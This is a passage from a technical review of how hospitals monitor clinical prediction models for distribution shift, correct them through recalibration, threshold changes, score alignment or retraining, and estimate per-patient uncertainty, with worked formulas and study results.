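where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the predicted labels. The second sum is the correction.

In an example with $\eta=1$, the deployed model is wrong on 6% of 1,500 unlabelled X-rays, judged by the second model's labels. Radiologists then label another 100 X-rays. The deployed model is wrong on 12% of these by the radiologists' labels and 7% by the second model's. The second model's labels therefore understate the error rate by 5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 6% + 5% = 11%. A poor second model makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

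The gain in speed was modest. In a test on images with increasing noise, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step, the real average error crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test that used only the labelled cases raised one at about step 800. A method that used no new labels raised no alarm during the experiment. When the deployed model was a language model answering questions, the error crossed the limit at step 280, the new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labelled-only test raised one at about step 530. These experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter level would mean longer delays.

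The method doesn't assume any particular kind of shift, which is an advantage over estimates based on confidence, but it assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of current cases. A hospital can arrange this for an X-ray classifier by asking radiologists to read a random selection, but no expert can supply the label early for a model that predicts death within 30 days.

### Outcomes for only some patients

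Hospitals rarely collect outcomes at random, and random collection is probably the assumption that clinical data violate most often. If doctors biopsy only the skin lesions that a model flags, the hospital never finds the cancers the model missed, so the model's measured sensitivity is 100% whatever its true sensitivity. Biopsying more flagged lesions would narrow the confidence interval around this estimate without correcting the error.

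Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for such selection when estimating how a model will perform at a new hospital. With $L$ for the model's error on a patient and $D=1$ if the outcome is on record, the expected error at the new hospital is

$$E_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(X)}{p_{\text{old}}(X)}\times\frac{D}{P_{\text{old}}(D=1\mid X)}\times L\right].$$

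The first fraction gives more weight to types of patients that are more common at the new hospital. The second gives more weight to patients from groups that doctors seldom tested, so a tested patient from a group with a 25% chance of testing counts four times. In experiments with intensive-care records, a refined version of this estimate was closer to the real error than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

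The formula works only if every kind of patient has some chance of being tested, so it can't help if doctors never biopsy unflagged lesions. It also assumes that the decision to test depends only on recorded data, and that the relation between those data and the outcome is the same at both hospitals. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that neither of these two assumptions can be tested directly with the available data. The first is doubtful on most wards, because a doctor may order a test when a patient looks ill in a way that nobody has recorded.

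Prediction-powered methods don't solve this problem on their own, as Ulichney and Coston also point out. The correction comes from the labelled patients, so it doesn't apply to patients whom doctors would never have tested.

### A trial of monitoring at two NHS trusts

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* monitors substitutes instead of outcomes. The study ran two commercial chest X-ray products on 898 past images at one British hospital trust and 564 at another. Each site kept its images and sent only summary results to a shared dashboard, where they appeared after an average of 20 seconds.

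At the first trust, the control charts raised four alarms. One product began to report more diffuse airspace opacity and fewer cases of two aortic abnormalities, and the other began to report more masses in the centre of the chest. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of charts. If each product had reported 20 findings, with separate charts for increases and decreases, chance alone would have produced about four alarms.

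The second trust had no such results because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers extracted them. This ordinary mistake would be serious in a system meant to investigate slow declines.

The study also tracked how often four readers at each trust accepted the software's answers. Over ten sessions, agreement stayed at about 72% at the first trust and rose from about 70% to 83% at the second, according to the fitted trends. The researchers suggest the rise may have come from automation bias, with readers starting to accept advice when their own judgment would have been better. But without verified diagnoses, they couldn't rule out that the readers had learned when to trust the software. The readers at the second trust were also less experienced and did the task alongside their normal work.

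The study shows that the software can run inside hospital networks, but the researchers didn't introduce a known failure to test whether the monitoring would catch it. The charts also reveal errors only if those errors change the rate of positive findings, which doesn't happen when new misses and new false findings cancel out.

### Data faults and changes in patients

A fall in recorded oxygen use could mean that patients are healthier or that a software update has emptied the field. The model receives the same inputs in both cases, but retraining would be the wrong response to the second. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, published a method in October 2026 that estimates the effects of the two causes separately. Applied to the oxygen example, it would work like this:

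1. Take old records with known outcomes, and find from the system's logs how often the oxygen field is now empty because of the fault.
2. Empty the field in the same share of the old records, and fill it with the default value that the live system uses.
3. Reweight the old patients so that their unaffected features, such as age and diagnosis, match those of current patients.
4. Run the model on these records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes, which gives an estimate of its current accuracy.
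5. Repeat the test without the fault. The difference is the accuracy that a repair would recover.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 public datasets and three business problems, with simulated faults. When values were missing from the 12 datasets, an estimate that assumed no change in accuracy was wrong by 3.4 percentage points on average. Reweighting alone reduced the error to 2.5 points, reproducing the fault alone to 2.7, and doing both to 1.7.

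The method can also help staff decide what to repair first. In a simulated 12-week deployment of a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription, a failure that removed many customers' profile data had little effect on the model in week 6, while a change in payment codes did more damage. But the method did not detect a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when cancellations nearly doubled for reasons unrelated to the simulated faults. It assumes that patients (or customers) with the same unaffected features still have the same outcomes, so it can't detect a change in that relationship.

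For hospitals, the assumption about missing values may be an even bigger problem. Leest and colleagues deleted values at random, but a laboratory fault might affect only the intensive care unit, where patients are sickest. The method can allow for this if the logs record which patients were affected. The logs must also distinguish lost results from tests that nobody ordered, because a doctor's decision not to order a test is information about the patient.

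## Correcting a model once a shift is found

The remedies for a shift range from changing one number in the model to switching the model off. A bigger change can correct more kinds of error, but it usually requires data from a larger number of recent patients with known outcomes, and hospitals often have too few.

| Remedy | What it changes | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| New alert threshold | Which scores trigger an alert | Recent scores, plus outcomes to check for missed cases |
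| Recalibration | The probabilities, but not the ranking | Outcomes for hundreds or thousands of patients |
| Prevalence correction | The probabilities, by one factor on the odds | The new prevalence |
| Alignment of scores | The scores, but not the ranking | A few hundred cases without outcomes |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the model's parameters | Outcomes, usually for more patients than recalibration |
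| Retraining | The whole model | Outcomes for many patients |
| Withdrawal | Whether anyone uses the model | None |

### Moving the alert threshold

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of Google's mammography software at two NHS screening services in London in 2023. With a threshold based on data from 2016, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, so the software still ranked cases by risk as well as it had before.

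The team could act this fast because it looked mainly at recall rates, which don't require diagnoses. But recall rates don't measure how many cancers a higher threshold misses. The two services found only 73 cancers among 9,266 women during the whole deployment, too few to estimate this reliably.

A hospital with several machines may need several thresholds. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial product on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. The best single threshold on its 0–100 scale was 23. Separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips cut the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, and the software caught 111 of the 130 cancers instead of 109. (The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, so the real gain is probably a bit smaller.)

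On the Philips machine, the software still missed 8 of 35 cancers, while the radiologists had missed 2. A lower threshold would have caught more cancers but also flagged more healthy women.

### Recalibrating the probabilities

A new threshold does nothing for a doctor who reads the predicted risk itself. Recalibration corrects the risks by fitting two numbers to recent outcomes:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=a+b\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}.$$

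The intercept $a$ moves every risk up or down, and the slope $b$ spreads the risks out or pulls them together. For example, the calibration slope of Kopanitsa's intensive-care model fell to 0.71. With $b=0.71$ and $a=0$, a predicted risk of 80% becomes 73%, and a risk of 5% becomes 11%. As long as $b$ is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so recalibration can't change the AUROC.

Re-estimating the intercept alone is often enough to correct a model. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that mostly affects children. Aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in the Suzhou cohort and 9.7% in the Fuzhou cohort. The researchers attributed the model's miscalibration to this difference and re-estimated only the intercept.

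### Correcting for a new prevalence

If prevalence is the only thing that has changed, the hospital doesn't need to fit anything. It multiplies the odds of every predicted risk by the factor from the first section:

$$k=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}.$$

If a model is trained where 10% of patients have the condition and used where 2% do, the factor $k$ is (0.02/0.98)/(0.10/0.90) = 0.184. A predicted risk of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. Multiplying these odds by $k$ gives new odds of 0.079, which is a corrected risk of about 7%. With more than two diagnoses, the program multiplies each probability by the ratio of that diagnosis's new prevalence to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

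The correction also changes who gets an alert. Suppose doctors want an alert whenever the risk exceeds 20%. They can keep that threshold, but after the correction only patients whose original score was above 58% will exceed it. If the hospital also raised the threshold, it would be correcting for the same shift twice.

The same formula does harm if the real change was in the scanner. In the example in the section on shift detection, false alerts from a new device made a true prevalence of 10% look like 16%. A hospital that believed this figure would multiply every patient's odds by about 1.7. The device has already made the scores of many healthy patients too high, and the correction would raise them further, from 30% to 42%, for example.

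Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis*, tested a correction based on the model's own outputs under different shifts in Spanish chest X-rays. The correction restored calibration when they raised the prevalence of pneumonia from 3% to 20%. It made calibration much worse when they instead raised one scanner's share of the images from 40% to 90%, and it also failed when both changes happened together.

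### Aligning scores after a scanner change

For a new scanner, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, proposed a correction that needs no diagnoses. They call it Unsupervised Prediction Alignment. It replaces each new score with the score at the same percentile in a reference sample:

1. Collect the model's scores on a reference sample, usually the one used to set the threshold, and on recent images from the new scanner.
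2. For each score $s$ on the new scanner, find the share of that scanner's scores at or below it, $F_{\text{new}}(s)$.
3. Replace $s$ with the reference score that has the same share at or below it, $F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(F_{\text{new}}(s))$.

A mammogram at the 95th percentile on the new scanner thus gets the score that was at the 95th percentile on the old one. For the yes/no decision, this is equivalent to moving the threshold until the model flags the same share of women as before, but alignment also corrects the scores.

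The researchers set a breast cancer model's threshold on images from a Hologic scanner so that sensitivity equalled specificity, then tested the model on images from three other makes of scanner. The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

| Scanner | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto (Hungary) | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens (UK) | 0.599 | 0.594 |
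| GE (UK) | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Alignment improved this index only for the Hungarian scanner. For the other two, the old threshold had raised either sensitivity or specificity and lowered the other, with almost no loss in their sum, and alignment largely restored the intended balance. Restoring it still matters because a screening programme chooses that balance deliberately.

Data from as few as 250 women were enough to fit the correction. Roschewitz and colleagues simulated a software update that sharpened the images, and refitted the correction every week on the previous two weeks of scores. The balance recovered quickly.

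On a new scanner, alignment cut the average calibration error from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the reference sample. But 0.13 is large when about 2% of images show cancer. The training set had 22.7% positive images, which probably inflated the scores, and alignment carries that inflation over to the new scanner.

The method relies on prevalence staying roughly the same. If cancer became twice as common, alignment would push the scores back down and hide the increase. A hospital can guard against this by first running the check from the team's 2024 work, which distinguishes a scanner change from a prevalence change. Alignment also can't improve the ranking, so it would not have fixed the software's performance on the Philips machine in the Swiss study.

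### Fine-tuning and retraining

When the ranking itself has worsened, the model's parameters have to change. Fine-tuning adjusts the existing parameters using local cases, while retraining fits the model from scratch. According to Guan and colleagues, fine-tuning works best when the old and new hospitals have similar data structures but differ in details such as demographics or imaging protocols.

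The evidence for these larger changes is thin. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, searched 4,457 publications and found only 15 studies that had tried to correct clinical models for changes over time. Calibration had deteriorated in all 11 studies that measured it, but discrimination had declined in only 3 of 12. The corrections generally preserved calibration but preserved discrimination less consistently. Refitting often improved calibration no more than simple recalibration did.

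The three studies with worse discrimination all used data from one Boston hospital, and two of them dealt with its switch to a new record-keeping system. Refitting on the previous year's data helped with the switch. Clinicians also helped by grouping the variables by hand into medical concepts, so that the old and new codes for one measurement counted as the same input. Mapping the codes automatically didn't work.

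In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured how much data each kind of update needs. They built a logistic regression on a 2015 survey of American high-school students to identify students who had reported a suicide attempt in the past year, then applied it to four later surveys. The AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the surveys, by about a fifth in 2017. They then updated the score with random samples of students, 50 times for each sample size. The table shows how often the score was closely calibrated (an intercept within 0.10 of zero and a slope between 0.90 and 1.10) after an update with 1,000 students.

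| Survey | Intercept only | Intercept and slope | Full refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

With only 250 students, a full refit lowered the AUROC by about 0.04. Those samples typically contained 19 to 27 attempts, far too few to estimate 14 predictor weights. A model built on the previous survey was not reliably better calibrated than the 2015 model.

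This comparison favors updating the intercept, because the slope of the old score had hardly changed. The refit also used nothing learned in 2015. An update that started from the old weights might have done better, but Ma and colleagues didn't test one. The score also describes past attempts in a school survey rather than future events in a clinic. Still, the number of outcomes should limit the choice of update in hospitals too, and a small hospital may have no more than 25 recent cases for updating a sepsis model.

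### Risks of frequent retraining

Updating a model on new cases can make it worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The risk is especially high for rare diseases that happen to be missing from the new data. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old cases into the new training data or freezing parts of the network, but preserving more of what the model learned earlier also slows its adaptation.

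Retraining can also build a data fault into the model. If a software update has emptied the oxygen field, a model retrained on those records learns to ignore oxygen, and it will go on ignoring it after someone repairs the field. The model's own mistakes can enter the data as well, when a false alarm influences the diagnosis that a doctor records. Guan and colleagues describe experiments in which repeated updates raised the false-positive rate while the AUROC looked stable. Training on the full history was safer than training on recent data alone. That is awkward advice after a change of record system, when the old data are the problem. (Retraining on patients whom the model helped to treat, as the section on drift explained, can teach it that they were never in danger.)

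Each update also replaces a validated model with one that nobody has used yet. Teams usually try many candidates and keep the one with the best validation score, which chance tends to inflate. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) counted how often an apparent improvement disappeared on data held out from the start. Across 12 clinical tasks, 20% of the updates that had raised the validation score were no better than the old model on the held-out data. Gains of half a percentage point or less were the least reliable. In five collections of mostly non-clinical data, between 38% and 64% of these small gains were false.

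Sunaryono proposes choosing an update on two thirds of the data and evaluating it on the remaining third, rotating the thirds. The hospital accepts the update only if the lower confidence limit of its gain exceeds a minimum set beforehand. None of the updates accepted this way on the clinical tasks was a false improvement. But the 12 tasks came from only six sources, and across those sources the reduction in false improvements was not statistically certain. The final test data came from the same datasets, so the experiment doesn't show whether an accepted update would still improve the model after another shift.

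Small losses in performance can add up over many updates, even when each new version looks about as good as the last. A hospital can guard against this by keeping the original version and running it silently on the same patients as a fixed point of comparison.

### Scheduled and alarm-triggered updates

A fixed schedule is simple to plan and doesn't depend on detecting the change, but it also updates models that don't need it. In 2021 the suicide screening score was still well calibrated, and updating it with small samples only made its calibration more erratic.

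*Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises a study by Davis and colleagues of a model for kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation. They compared leaving the model alone, retraining it every year, and updating it when monitoring indicated a need. Over six years, the monitored model needed retraining once and recalibration twice, and was better calibrated. The unchanged model overestimated the risk. Alarm-triggered retraining also outperformed retraining at fixed intervals in the Toronto study, although the size of the benefit reported there isn't credible.

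Davis and colleagues also developed a rule for deciding how much to change a model. It compares leaving the model as it is, recalibrating it and refitting it on recent data, then selects the simplest option that performs statistically as well as the more complex ones. With few cases, it therefore tends to select a small change or none.

Ma and colleagues recommend auditing after every survey and after any known change in how the data are collected, but updating only if the audit finds an error large enough to affect decisions. A hospital could likewise check its model regularly, run an extra check after an alarm, and update the model only occasionally. An update may also need a regulator's approval, unless the manufacturer arranged that approval in advance.

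### Withdrawal

Switching a model off requires no data, which makes it the safest option when staff know it is wrong but can't yet say how. The University of Michigan was in that position with its sepsis alerts in April 2020, when it had hardly any Covid-19 outcomes to recalibrate with. Withdrawal can also be partial. Blum and colleagues suggest that a screening programme might stop using the software on one make of machine and keep it on the others.

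Switching the software off works only if people can take over its work. In the screening workflow that Kelly and colleagues propose, the software replaces the second of two human readers, and a person still reads the mammograms it can't process. Their simulation estimated that this would cut reading time by 32%. A service that had reduced its staff to match would have too few readers if it had to switch the software off.

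## How a model estimates confidence for one patient

Switching a model off withholds all its predictions, including those that are still accurate. If each prediction came with a confidence estimate, clinicians could keep using the model for some patients and rely on their own judgment for others. Confidence here means either the probability a classifier assigns to its answer, or an interval or score that shows how reliable a predicted risk is.

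Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of cancer for two patients, with a 95% interval of 15% to 26% for the first and 3% to 60% for the second. The interval shows how much the prediction could have differed if the developers had built the model from another sample of patients. A narrow interval usually means that the training data included many similar people, while a wide one usually means that the patient has an unusual combination of characteristics. If doctors operate when the risk is above 10%, nearly every version of the model would place the first patient above that threshold, but many would place the second below it.

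The interval describes a risk that the patient shares with others. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that a predicted risk applies to everyone with the same inputs. Adding another input, such as family history, puts the patient in a different group with a different risk.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in practice

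The 20% reflects aleatoric uncertainty, the part that comes from chance and would remain even with the best possible model. The width of the interval reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of relevant data.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives examples from heart and brain recordings. A disconnected lead destroys the signal and causes aleatoric uncertainty. A second opinion won't help, so staff should record again. A new type of recording device causes epistemic uncertainty, and a clinician may read the recording correctly even if the model can't.

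Current methods can't reliably separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in classifiers, although knowing which kind a prediction has would be useful. Their estimates of the two tend to rise and fall together, and they fail to detect epistemic uncertainty when aleatoric uncertainty is high.

| Method | Uncertainty it mainly reflects | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability, with temperature scaling | Aleatoric | Almost none |
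| Bootstrap interval | Epistemic, from limited training data | Hundreds or thousands of extra models |
| Deep ensemble | Both | Typically 5 to 10 times the training, storage and computing |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Both | One network, but many runs per patient |
| Out-of-distribution score | Epistemic, from unfamiliar inputs | A comparison with the training data |

### The model's own probability

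A neural network calculates a score $z_k$ for each possible diagnosis and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by one number, the temperature $T$:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Developers choose the $T$ that best fits the labels in a validation set. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. With two possible answers, $T=2$ turns 90% into 75%, and $T=0.8$ turns it into 94%. When there are only two answers, the method is the same as recalibration with an intercept of 0 and a slope of $1/T$.

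Temperature scaling can correct a network that is overconfident on average. But *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* notes that the method applies the same correction to everyone and gives no signal about the individual case. Two patients with the same original probability get the same corrected probability, even if only one of them resembles anyone in the training data.

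A model can even become more confident as patients differ more from those in its training data. A simple risk model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so an extreme input pushes the probability towards 0 or 100%. If a typing error turns a temperature of 38.0 into 380, the model may predict death with near certainty. Neural networks can also become more confident on unusual inputs, because they divide all possible inputs into regions that may extend far beyond the training data.

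### Bootstrap intervals

Bootstrapping imitates what would happen if developers could collect their data again:

1. Draw a random sample from the development data, of the same size as the original. Each patient can be drawn more than once, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Build a new model from this sample, repeating every step, including the choice of variables.
3. Do this hundreds or thousands of times.
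4. Calculate the patient's risk with each model. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, show how much the uncertainty of a patient's predicted risk depends on the amount of data. They built two models to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from a random 500 of them, of whom 35 had died. They then built 10,000 bootstrap models for each. With the small dataset, one patient had a predicted risk of 24%, with an interval of about 8% to 58%.

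The method works with any kind of model, but rebuilding a large neural network thousands of times is rarely practical. A hospital that buys a model usually can't calculate the intervals, because developers seldom release the bootstrap models or the original data.

A more basic problem is that the bootstrap repeats only the sampling and keeps the hospital, definitions and modelling approach the same. Barreñada and colleagues measured the variation this leaves out, using models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They built models in 594 ways, varying the type of model, the definitions of some measurements, the handling of missing data and the hospital that supplied the training data (in Leuven, Rome or Malmö). For each way, they trained a model on each of 100 random samples, which gave 59,400 predictions for each of 100 test patients. The table shows the average width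 of the range that contained 95% of a patient's predicted risks.

| Patients in each training sample | Sampling alone | All sources |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points |

With 10,000 patients, an ordinary interval around the estimated risk would be very narrow, even though equally reasonable modelling choices could have given a very different figure. On average, 11% of the models would have led to a different decision about surgery than the majority did.

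Validation would have ruled out some of the 59,400 models as poor, so the range partly overstates the disagreement among models that a hospital would consider. But all the models used the same six predictors, and other predictors would have added disagreement. The larger training samples were also synthetic, generated from about 1,000 or fewer real patients per hospital.

Local outcomes can reveal some of what the bootstrap misses. Riley and colleagues describe a validation of a model for breast cancer recurrence in which patients with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 25% to 45%. This interval comes from new patients, so it can reveal a shift. But it applies to everyone with the same predicted risk, even if their characteristics are very different, and calculating it requires known outcomes.

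### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Its prediction is the average of their probabilities. These probabilities tend to be similar where the training data determine the answer, and may differ elsewhere.

Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar spread from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this when the network is in use, so each run on the same patient gives a slightly different answer. Using one network saves training time and storage, but every answer comes from that network, and the spread depends partly on how many units the developer switches off.

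A standard way to separate disagreement from chance uses entropy, $H$, which for a yes/no outcome is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 at certainty. If $p_1,\dots,p_K$ are the individual predictions and $\bar p$ is their average, the disagreement is

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k).$$

If five networks all predict 50%, then $I=1-1=0$, and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If they predict 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but $I=1-0.58=0.42$, so a large part counts as epistemic.

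This calculation fails when the networks agree for a bad reason. If they have all learned to recognise pneumonia from a hospital's metal markers, they can all be confident and wrong about an X-ray from another hospital. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà argue in *Trust Issues* (2020) that combining networks mainly widens the uncertain zone around the boundary between two answers, and that much of the false confidence far from the training data remains.

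### Scores for unfamiliar patients

An out-of-distribution score measures how unlike the training data a patient is, without asking whether the prediction is right. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the training data and $\Sigma$ describes how the inputs vary together. A slow pulse and a high fever may each be fairly common, but a patient with both gets a large distance if they rarely occur together. For neural networks, developers usually apply the formula to the network's internal numbers. Another option is to measure how well an autoencoder reconstructs a case, because it tends to do badly on unfamiliar ones.

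In *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, Van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler score on a model that classifies thymus tumours as low or high risk. The model uses two measurements from CT scans and was trained on only 100 patients. The score is $D\times D/a$, where $D$ is the patient's distance to the nearest training patient with the predicted class and $a$ is the distance to the nearest with the other class. Lower scores mean more certainty, and a patient identical to a training case of the predicted class gets 0.

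The score can miss outliers, as van Daalen and colleagues acknowledge. A patient at a distance of 2 from the nearest high-risk case and 8 from the nearest low-risk one has a "high risk" score of $2\times2/8=0.5$. A patient at a distance of 0.5 from both has the same score, even though the first patient is unlike anyone in the training data and the second is an ordinary borderline case.

### Early tests under shift

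Confidence is most useful if it falls when accuracy does. The standard early test is a 2019 benchmark by Google researchers, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues). It used photographs, news text and advertising data, but no patient records. The researchers distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as adding blur or noise, at five strengths. Confidence became less reliable as the shift grew, with every method they tested. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy for a set of small photographs.

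| Method | Median across distortions | Exceeded by the worst quarter of distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 12.7 points | 28.8 points |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 points | 18.0 points |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 points | 17.4 points |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 3.7 points | 11.0 points |

Ensembles performed best overall under shift, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger didn't give the same benefit. On the advertising data, calibration under shift was worse with temperature scaling than with no correction.

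Even ensembles were often wrong when they reported high confidence. In a test that mixed DNA from bacterial types in the training data with DNA from types absent from it, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct.

Ulmer and colleagues tested uncertainty methods on medical records the following year and got worse results. Their models predicted death in intensive care using two American databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. When they multiplied one input by up to 10,000, most models became more confident. They also left groups of patients out of the training data, such as people with epilepsy or those admitted as emergencies, and checked whether uncertainty was higher for them. In MIMIC-III, the methods could pick out only newborns.

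The models could barely distinguish emergency patients from the patients they were trained on, but their AUROC for predicting death was only 0.71 to 0.74 in this group, compared with about 0.85 overall for most of the models.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated this work with newer methods and a newer version of MIMIC. The table shows each score's AUROC for separating unfamiliar patients from familiar ones when the training data came from MIMIC.

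| Score | Patients from eICU | Patients from other intensive care units | Patients aged 70 or under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network's own probability | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Residual network, Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Transformer's own probability | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Autoencoder | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The training patients all came from a cardiovascular unit for the middle column and were all over 70 for the last column. The 0.20 means the network was usually more confident about patients from the other database than about patients from its own. A transformer, a newer type of network, was less overconfident, and distance scores nearly solved the problem for patients from another database. No method reliably recognised the younger patients.

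These results measure whether a patient looks unfamiliar, not whether the prediction is wrong. In the study by Ulmer and colleagues, the two databases hardly overlapped, but models trained on one predicted deaths well in the other, so a perfect detector would have flagged almost every new patient unnecessarily.

### Clinical tests from 2025 and 2026

*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) supports that distinction. The study tested eight methods on fetal ultrasound images. Its main network identified which part of the fetus an image showed, and was less accurate on images from another site and from cheaper scanners in Africa. Uncertainty from a second network, trained to recognise the scanner, was best for detecting the unfamiliar images, but uncertainty from the main network was generally better for deciding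 which of that network's predictions to withhold.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar mismatch when it ranked 15 methods twice, first by how well they detected unfamiliar images and then by a direct measure of error from lack of knowledge. For a set of MRI scans, the agreement between the two rankings was −0.30, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A hospital that wants to avoid errors therefore shouldn't choose a method by its detection results.

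Newer evidence on temperature scaling is consistent with the 2019 benchmark. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from Stanford and tested them on images from the MIMIC database. The AUROC for collapsed lungs and for fluid around the lungs fell by 0.07 to 0.13. Temperature scaling, fitted on 202 Stanford images, barely changed the calibration error on the MIMIC images. The error stayed at 18 points for one network's predictions of fluid.

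Temperature scaling also increased the average confidence in wrong answers in all four comparisons, for example from 72% to 76%. This was bound to happen because the fitted temperatures were all below 1, which makes every answer more confident, right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues treat the increase as their main warning, but the lack of improvement in calibration is better evidence. Labelling may explain part of the calibration error, since the training data counted uncertain findings as present and the test data left them out.

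The advantage of ensembles is less certain than it was in 2019. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) cites a study in which simple uncertainty measures from one model beat an ensemble when a model that describes X-rays in words was applied to a different dataset. Evidential networks need less computation than ensembles because they estimate uncertainty in a single run, but *probly* (2026), a comparison of many methods, found them among the worst at detecting unfamiliar photographs.

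*Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) reports the most encouraging clinical result. In a sample of 300 patients from an outside cohort, the 30% of records with the highest epistemic uncertainty contained about 61% of the errors, so their error rate was about 3.6 times that of the rest. Sending those records to a specialist would be worthwhile, but about 39% of the errors would still go unflagged.

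Uncertainty can also help locate errors after a model has become too inaccurate to use. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) added strong noise and blur to the images given to a model that outlines structures. The overlap between its outlines and the correct ones fell from 0.76 to 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1. The AUROC for detecting wrong pixels from the model's uncertainty fell less, from 0.77 to 0.66. Most pixels were wrong by then, so deferring the most uncertain ones helped little. The paper recommends flagging whole images instead.

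A hospital also has to decide how much uncertainty is too much. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* warns against assuming that one threshold works in every setting, so a hospital should check its threshold on its own patients. Many developers haven't even tested uncertainty on outside data. For example, *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, which compared methods for predicting the results of head and neck radiotherapy, used patients from a single institution.

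### Whether to report intervals around individual risks

Riley and colleagues argue that developers should report the uncertainty of every model's individual predictions. Reviewers and regulators can see from wide intervals that a model had too little data, and which patients it serves badly. In one model of emergency care after chemotherapy, predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for patients from other ethnic groups.

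They also consulted patients. Groups involved in STANDING Together, a project on diversity in health data, generally wanted to know how uncertain the predictions about them were. A group for the bone cancer Ewing sarcoma wanted doctors to include intervals when explaining treatment choices. One member recalled a consultant giving a patient a "70% chance of survival" and thought that knowing the interval might have changed the treatment. That member accepted that some patients would rather not know.

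These conversations were with people already involved in research, so they don't show how common such wishes are. Riley and colleagues don't recommend showing intervals to every patient by default. Guidance on patient decision aids also urges caution, because this kind of uncertainty can be distressing and hard to understand.

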